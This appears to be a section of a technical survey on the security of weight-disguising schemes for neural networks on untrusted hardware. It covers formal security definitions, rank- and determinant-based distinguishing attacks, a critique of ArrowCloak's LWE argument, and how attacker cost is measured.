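Designers usually offer the failure of attacks they chose themselves as evidence that a scheme is secure. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers show that "a handful of obvious inversions fail" and then declare the scheme secure. ArrowCloak resisted the ArrowMatch attack in 2025, but a year later the ArrowRevelio attack recovered nearly the whole model. A failed attack is better evidence if the attackers knew the scheme and built the attack for it. Zhou and colleagues' own column-mixing scheme has not yet passed such a test.

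Low surrogate accuracy shows that one way of training from the disguised weights didn't work. Designers often compare this accuracy with the black-box baseline, but Zhou and colleagues describe the baseline as an empirical reference point, not a guarantee. The baseline rises if the attacker has more data or a better training method, so a scheme that matches it in one test may not match it in another.

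### The parts of a definition

A usable definition has to settle five things:

- **What the attacker sees.** This includes every disguised matrix, the inputs that the TEE releases and the results that the GPU computes, for all layers and all versions of the disguise.
- **What the attacker knows beforehand.** It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the public checkpoint and how the scheme works, and has some training data. Only the keys and the private weights stay secret.
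- **What the attacker may do.** *Game of Arrows* and Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol and records everything. Saini and colleagues' attacker sent zeros to the TEE, so a proof under the milder assumption would not cover that attack.
- **What counts as success.** The attacker might want a copy that agrees with the victim on 95% of inputs, the value of a single weight, or the name of the checkpoint.
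- **A bound on every efficient attacker.** The definition limits the success of anyone with a given amount of computing power, including people who use attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The designers' stated goal, according to *Game of Arrows*, is to leave the attacker with nothing better than a black-box attack. A definition could express this as

P(success with the disguised weights) ≤ P(success without them) + ε

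where both sides refer to the best attacker with the same budget of time, queries and data. Suppose that an attacker with 1,000 queries and a day of computing has a 20% chance of building a good enough copy without the weights. If ε is 0.01, the disguised weights may raise that chance to 21% at most. The disguise takes no blame for what the model's answers reveal.

Nobody can test a scheme against every possible attacker, so a designer has to prove the bound. The proof can show either that the exposed data contains almost no information about the secret, or that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard.

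### Which of two matrices did the developer disguise?

Cryptographers often use a distinguishing test to define what it means to hide data. For weight matrices, it works as follows:

1. The attacker names two matrices of the same shape, W₀ and W₁.
2. The developer tosses a coin to choose one, picks new secret keys and disguises it.
3. The attacker looks at the result and guesses which matrix it came from.

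A scheme passes the test if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than blind guessing, which works half the time. Because the attacker chooses both matrices, the test accounts for anything the attacker might already know about the weights.

Shuffling and scaling columns fails this test. Let W₀ have the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let W₁ have the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the attacker receives (0, 3) and (2, 0), the original must be W₀, because shuffling and scaling keep each column on the same line through the origin. The attacker wins every time, and the same attack works on a matrix with 768 columns, even though they have 768! possible orders.

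An added low-rank mask changes the directions, but the attacker can still tell two weight matrices apart by their rank. Let W₀ be the zero matrix and W₁ the n × n identity matrix. After the developer adds a mask of rank r, the disguised W₀ has rank at most r, and the disguised W₁ has rank at least n − r. With n = 768 and r = 2, the attacker has to tell a rank of at most 2 from a rank of at least 766.

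This works for any r below 384. At rank 384, the TEE's correction takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication it protects. Every low-rank mask that saves arithmetic on such a layer therefore fails the test, however the developer chooses the random numbers.

Combining the disguises doesn't help. Suppose the developer uses the full formula (W + S + L)DΠ with a low-rank mask of rank 2 and a sparse mask that changes 1% of the weights. The attacker chooses a matrix of zeros and a matrix of random numbers, the developer disguises one of them, and the attacker calculates the determinants of many 3×3 blocks of the result. Every 3×3 block of a rank-2 matrix has a determinant of zero, and shuffling or scaling the columns doesn't change that. The sparse mask leaves at least 91% of the blocks unchanged. Most determinants are therefore zero if the developer disguised the zeros, and almost none are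 otherwise.

The same attack defeats the repair that Zhou and colleagues propose. This repair combines at most four masked weights into each exposed one, so the sparse mask affects at most 4% of the exposed weights. At least 64% of the blocks still have a determinant of zero.

Designers can fairly object that no real model has a weight matrix of zeros, and the repaired scheme may still protect one despite failing this test. A more realistic test would require the attacker to choose two fine-tuned versions of the same checkpoint. Shuffling and scaling would still fail, because the exposed directions would match one version exactly. A low-rank mask might do better if the difference between the versions is also low-rank, since the mask could then cover it. The designer would still have to prove that the sizes of the numbers don't reveal which version was disguised.

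### What a proof about low-rank masks can promise

*Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) proves what such masks hide under ideal conditions. A user adds a new low-rank mask to each of two matrices and sends the masked matrices to a server, which multiplies them. The entries come from a finite set of q values with its own arithmetic. If q = 2, for example, the entries are bits and 1 + 1 = 0.

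If the original entries are completely random, the masks hide them well. For any yes-or-no question about the matrices fixed in advance, the masked data raises the server's best chance of answering correctly by at most q⁻ʳ/2. For bits (q = 2) and masks of rank r = 10, the server has less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any chosen entry, even with unlimited computing power.

This doesn't contradict the rank test, because there the attacker knows that the matrix is one of two candidates, while here it could be any matrix. The mask still limits which originals are possible, because the original can differ from the masked version only by a matrix of rank r or less. If only one plausible candidate meets this condition, the server can identify the original.

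A real network is much more like the rank test. Cohen and colleagues extend their bound to matrices that aren't completely random by multiplying it by 2^(Δ/2), where Δ is how many bits of information the server has about them beforehand. For matrices of bits and masks of rank 10, the bound becomes useless once Δ reaches 20. Two 768×768 matrices of bits contain about 1.18 million bits, so knowing just 20 of them in advance is enough to void the guarantee, and an attacker with a public checkpoint knows far more than that.

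A mask can hide each part of a matrix without hiding the whole. If the entries are bits and the mask is the product of two random factors of width 10, the masked matrix is almost independent of any single row of the original. The probability of any event involving both differs by at most 1/512 from what it would be if they were independent. But anyone who sees the full masked matrix still knows that the original differs from it by a matrix of rank at most 10. Tests of individual rows or columns can therefore look reassuring even when a scheme is weak.

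Low-rank masks do badly under differential privacy, a common definition that limits how much changing one entry of a matrix can affect what the server receives. The definition has two parameters, ε and δ, and gives no guarantee when δ = 1. For 768×768 matrices of bits, a rank-2 mask and ε = 1, the researchers' formula gives a δ of at least 0.99 for any method of choosing the mask independently of the matrix.

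### When publishing the weights satisfies the definition

The distinguishing test doesn't suit standalone disguises, because the attacker can run the disguised network and see which of the two functions it computes. Cryptographers therefore use a version in which both candidates compute the same function. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient procedure that rewrites a program without changing its function. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell from the rewritten version which one was the original.

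For some networks, putting the weights into canonical form satisfies this definition perfectly. Take tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. By Sussmann's theorem, two such networks that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. For example, these are the same function:

3 tanh(2x + 1) − 5 tanh(x − 4)

5 tanh(−x + 4) + 3 tanh(2x + 1)

Suppose a developer makes every incoming weight positive by flipping signs, then sorts the neurons by incoming weight. Both networks become −5 tanh(x − 4) + 3 tanh(2x + 1). Since the two files are identical, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell which network the developer started with. But the file contains all the weights, and the attacker can study or retrain the network as easily as before.

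The argument needs three conditions:

- Any two networks in the class that compute the same function must differ only by symmetries that the canonical form removes. For ReLU networks, this rules out those with hidden symmetries.
- The developer must be able to compute the canonical form efficiently, including when neurons tie.
- The arithmetic must be exact, since rounding could leave traces of the original. For ReLU networks with fractional weights, the developer can divide each neuron's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values instead of their length, which avoids square roots.

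Under these conditions, no other disguise that stays within the class can hide more, because anyone can convert its output to the same canonical form. To hide more, the developer has to leave the class, for instance by adding neurons that no efficient method can remove or by turning the network into a different kind of program. Even then, the definition guarantees only that the disguise hides which of several equivalent programs the developer started with. Here those programs all have the same weights up to symmetry, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

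Nobody has proved that a complete transformer meets the first condition, so the argument doesn't yet cover language models. An attacker can still undo the known symmetries of such a model.

### ArrowCloak's appeal to a hard problem

ArrowCloak is unusual because its designers did make a cryptographic argument. They say that the scheme "can be reduced to the LWE problem". LWE stands for Learning with Errors, a problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on. The attacker receives a random matrix A and a vector

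b = As + e (mod q)

and has to find the secret vector s. The vector e contains small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Suppose q is 17, one row of A is (3, 5), the secret is (2, 4) and the error is 1. Then 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 + 1 = 27, and the attacker sees the remainder, 10. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the secret from enough rows.

ArrowCloak adds multiples of one secret vector to the columns of a layer, then scales and shuffles them. Let H stand for all these steps together, so that W̃ = WH. If W_pre is the public matrix, then

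W_pre = W̃H⁻¹ + (W_pre − W)

This resembles the LWE formula, with W̃ as the known matrix, H⁻¹ as the secret and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. Liu and colleagues found that the argument fails in three respects.

The reduction from ArrowCloak to LWE goes in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is hard to break would need to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem, so that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. Rewriting ArrowCloak to look like LWE doesn't show that it is hard to break, because an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. For example, finding the shortest round trip through many cities is hard in general but easy if the cities all lie along one straight road.

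The arithmetic also doesn't match that of LWE, which uses whole numbers. The designers therefore multiply each matrix by a large number and round the result. If they multiply by 16, the equation 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 becomes 8 × 4 = 2, which is wrong by a factor of 16 because the left side contains the multiplier twice. Taking remainders doesn't remove the extra factor. The designers could rescale the product, but they would also have to account for the rounding errors, and they do neither in their published argument.

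Finally, ArrowCloak's numbers don't follow the distributions used in standard LWE. There, the known matrix is completely random and the errors are independent of it, whereas in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. The secret, H, is also highly structured. For a layer of width 768, about 2,300 numbers and the order of the columns determine H, while an arbitrary matrix of that size has 589,824 entries.

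The designers checked that the changes from fine-tuning follow a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. Liu and colleagues repeated the check on six models. All 73 protected layers of BERT-base passed, but only 39 of 48 in GPT-2 did, and none of the 128 layers in either of the two image generators. Although BERT-base passed, the ArrowRevelio attack recovered the position of every column in it. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuning of an image classifier with artificial bell-curve noise, the attack still recovered 99.91% of the positions.

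These flaws in the argument don't show by themselves that ArrowCloak is easy to break. ArrowRevelio shows that separately.

### MOSAIC's critique and its alternative

In MOSAIC, a preprint released on July 31, 2026, Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had also criticised the argument. According to Liu and colleagues, the critique is that an attacker can tell when the changes from fine-tuning are replaced with fresh, independent noise. In real LWE the errors are already independent noise, so replacing them would change nothing. Like a distinguishing test, this exposes a flaw in the argument without recovering any weights.

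MOSAIC also proposes a scheme with a cryptographic basis. According to a short summary on zkSecurity's news site, the scheme runs models with around 70 billion weights on untrusted hardware and bases its security on LWE and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise. Cohen and colleagues explain that it combines low-rank factors with additional noise, and that the user recovers only an approximate result.

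The noise defeats the rank test, because even a disguised matrix of zeros now has a high rank. Under the LWE assumption, a random low-rank matrix plus small noise looks completely random in modular arithmetic if the rank is high enough. Encryption based on LWE typically needs a secret of at least several hundred numbers, and the rank plays a similar role here. At a rank of 512, the correction for a square layer of width 768 would take a third more arithmetic than the multiplication it protects. At width 8,192, it would take an eighth as much arithmetic as the multiplication. Masks with this kind of security may therefore suit very large models better than models on phones.

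*Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports a test in which MOSAIC needed one trusted and three untrusted data-centre GPUs because the masked weights took up about 290 GB. For each generated token, the untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds and the trusted one took 43. A device whose trusted GPU had enough memory for the whole model wouldn't need a disguise.

There is little evidence on accuracy. The zkSecurity summary mentions that the disguised model scored close to the undisguised one on one programming test, and a reader commented below it that small errors could build up in long answers. The security claim also needs the scrutiny that ArrowCloak's received, including checks of the direction of the reduction, the arithmetic and the distributions.

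*SLIP* (2024), another exception to the general lack of proofs, describes its protocol as provably secure. The protocol splits each weight matrix into a sensitive part for secure hardware and a remainder for a cheaper, exposed device. A proof that the protocol leaks nothing beyond the exposed part would not establish how much someone with the public checkpoint could learn from that part.

### A game in which the attacker builds a copy

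Zhou and colleagues come closest to a security definition specific to disguised networks. In their extraction game, the attacker knows the architecture, the public checkpoint and the scheme, and has a fixed amount of labelled data. The attacker records a fixed number of disguised versions, along with the inputs and results that pass through the GPU, and may choose new inputs based on earlier results. The attacker wins by building a surrogate whose accuracy is at most five percentage points below the victim's.

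This covers most of what a definition needs and makes results comparable. Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on 60 combinations of model, task and disguise. The recovered models were at most 2.93 points less accurate than a model built with full access to the weights.

However, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the game defines a successful attack but doesn't imply that any scheme prevents one. A security claim would have to add that every efficient attacker wins with at most some small probability.

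The five-point margin can also make a secure scheme look insecure. If the victim is 92% accurate and an attacker can reach 88% by training the public checkpoint, the attacker wins without looking at the disguised weights, and would win even if the whole model ran inside a TEE. This didn't affect the published tests, where the black-box baseline was at least 17.9 points below full access, but it could affect tests with an easier task or more data. Comparing the attacker's chances with and without the disguised weights, as in the formula above, would solve the problem.

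The game would also need a second version that measures agreement with the victim, for attackers who want to build adversarial examples.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that combining two disguises makes a model no easier to extract than either disguise alone. This holds only if an attacker who sees one disguise could efficiently produce, without knowing the weights, exactly what they would see if the developer used both. Adding a secret shuffle to another disguise usually meets this condition, because the attacker can shuffle the columns too. But if one step multiplies the weights by a secret number and the next divides them by the same number, the steps cancel and expose the original weights. The steps therefore need independent keys, and the designer has to check the condition for the whole scheme.

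Under the theorem, a combination of disguises is no easier to break than its parts, but it can still be easy to break if the parts are weak. Zhou and colleagues call (W + S + L)DΠ the "security boundary" of its family because every efficient combination is a special case of it. Undisguised W is also a special case, in which both masks are zero and the columns keep their order and scale. The protection therefore depends on how the developer chooses the keys, which the formula doesn't specify.

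### What raising the attacker's cost is worth

Designers can reply that a disguise doesn't have to be unbreakable. *Game of Arrows* describes the aim as forcing attackers to use slower and more expensive methods, and this can be enough. If a developer replaces a model every three months, a disguise that takes six months to break protects each version for as long as it is in use.

To support this argument, designers would have to measure the attacker's effort. They could fix a level of agreement with the victim model, such as 95%, and report the fewest queries any known attack needs to reach it with the disguised weights, with the original weights and with neither. Suppose these numbers are 2,000, 1,000 and 100,000. The disguise has then doubled the number of queries, but the exposed weights still save the attacker 98% of them. A full comparison would also count training data, computing time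 and expert labour.

The comparison should also include the burden on the developer. Huang and colleagues found that disguising models that run on phones generally slows them only modestly, but uses more memory, makes the app larger and complicates integration with the hardware.

Expert labour is probably the largest cost of breaking a new scheme, but once someone publishes the code for an attack, others can run it on every model that uses the same scheme without repeating that work. Cost estimates should therefore be dated, and they are more credible if independent researchers have had time and a reason to attack the scheme, such as a prize offered by the developer.

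Such measurements can also show whether a change favours the defender or the attacker. When Liu and colleagues raised the rank of ArrowCloak's mask on BERT-base from 1 to 32, the TEE's correction took 32 times as much arithmetic, while the attack's running time rose by about half, from 11.5 to 17.2 seconds.
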